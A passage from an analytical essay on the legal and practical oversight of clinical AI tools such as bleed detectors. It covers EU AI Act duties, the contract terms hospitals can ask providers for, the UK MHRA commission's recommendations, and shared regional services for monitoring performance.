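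The programme is useful but overstates the legal requirements in places. Hospitals following it would carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment for every high-risk system, but Article 27 requires one only for systems that are high-risk under Annex III. A hospital would need one for the emergency triage program but not for a bleed detector that is high-risk only as a medical device. The guidance appeared in June 2026, just before the amendment, so its August 2026 deadline and its account of Article 4 are out of date. Its table lists the committee, the supplier audits and the local tests as best practice, so a hospital short of money can lawfully postpone the steps most likely to reveal a bad product.

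One of its examples shows how local findings can add to clinicians' work. The centre discovers that the developer trained the system mainly on North American and European patients. It cannot change the model, so it tells doctors to check the recommendations more closely for patients of Asian or African descent. This is better than ignoring the problem, but unless the hospital also gives those doctors more time, the instruction merely makes it easier to blame them later.

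### What a contract can secure

The provider's complete technical file is for the authorities and notified bodies. Hospitals, as customers, are entitled only to the instructions for use, although Dennstädt and colleagues assume that the provider must give them the complete file. A hospital that wants the full test results has to ask for them in the contract.

The amended Article 25 requires a provider and the companies that supply its models or components to agree in writing on information and technical access. The Act has no equivalent requirement for the hospital's contract with the provider. In *The contractual vacuum*, Abdulbari (2026) argues that public bodies which buy AI as an online service on standard commercial terms may be unable to reconstruct, explain or correct decisions for which they remain responsible. The paper concerns public administration in general, but a hospital that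 uses a cloud-based detector is in much the same position.

| Contract term | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Export of all log entries, including those for unflagged scans | The hospital sees only the figures the provider chooses to display |
| Notice of each update, with test results, before it goes live | A changed model runs for weeks before anyone tests it |
| Performance figures from other hospitals, by type of scanner | A widespread fault looks like local bad luck |
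| Audit rights that extend to subcontractors | The provider replies that another company holds the information |
| A deadline for explaining serious errors | An investigation stalls while the detector stays in use |
| No fees while the hospital suspends use for safety reasons | Managers have a financial reason to keep a doubtful system running |
| Handover of the logs when the contract ends | The records disappear with the supplier |

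Abdulbari recommends audit rights that extend to every supplier in the chain. Dennstädt and colleagues' example contract gives the provider 48 hours to explain the cause of a high-priority incident. The last row is also a practical concern, since several of the English radiotherapy departments had to replace their software after its maker left the market.

Providers can object that open-ended audits are expensive and expose trade secrets. Using an independent auditor bound to secrecy would address much of that objection. But a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get any of these terms, or a lawyer who knows to ask for them. Joint purchasing would help, and hospitals can start from the European Commission's model clauses for public buyers of AI.

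A supplier's assurance may also be a poor legal defence. Abdulbari describes a case in which the UK Court of Appeal ruled against a police force that had not taken reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. The equality duty behind that ruling also applies to NHS hospitals.

### Who else could carry the load

The UK, which is outside the AI Act, has considered this question in the most detail recently. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up an independent commission in September 2025, which gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its report, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, appeared on 10 September 2026.

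The commission wants manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators each to have distinct responsibilities. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission recommends that contracts set out both sides' risk controls, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Health departments would develop a toolbox to help hospitals assess whether they are ready for a particular product, and hospitals would share their methods in a common repository. Manufacturers would report more regularly on performance, including any decline.

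The official press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), describes another proposal, under which new models would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation once they had proved safe in real use. It compares this to a learner driver's plates. The commission also recommends continuous monitoring, a public search tool for safety information, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. The government has yet to respond. In the same release, Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, says the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to do this at scale. Close supervision would need staff, and the hospitals able to provide it are probably those that already monitor well.

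Providers are well placed to do much of the work because they already have a legal duty to monitor their products after sale, employ the engineers, and can compare results across many customers. But they also have a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong, and they usually lack the final diagnoses that would reveal a missed bleed.

A shared regional service could solve the problem of small numbers. Ten hospitals like the general hospital would together see about 200 bleeds in three weeks. They would expect ten misses if sensitivity were 95%, and thirty if it had fallen to 85%. An alarm set at 18 misses would detect that fall almost every time, and would go off by chance in about 1% of three-week periods. One hospital could not reliably distinguish 95% from 85% sensitivity in the same time. The service would also have to check each site and scanner type separately, because the combined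 total could hide a fault at one hospital.

Parts of such a service exist. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes two American College of Radiology programmes: Assess-AI, which monitors how algorithms perform in real use, and ARCH-AI, a quality scheme for departments that use AI. A more ambitious American plan, reported in Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024), would have created a network of "assurance labs" to validate systems and track their performance. Shared services need compatible logs, a lawful basis for combining the data, and someone at each hospital to confirm the diagnoses.

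Unlike hospitals and shared services, regulators can compel a provider to hand over data or withdraw a product. They are less suited to daily monitoring because they mostly depend on what others report. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), from HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, supports the shared model on the grounds that no single organisation can manage the safety of AI.

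The most workable arrangement is probably for providers to supply the logs and pay part of the cost, a regional service to do the statistics, and regulators to act on the results. The hospital would still have to tell the service when it replaces a scanner, and keep someone on duty who can stop the detector, though on a Saturday night that person may also be the radiologist with thirty scans waiting.
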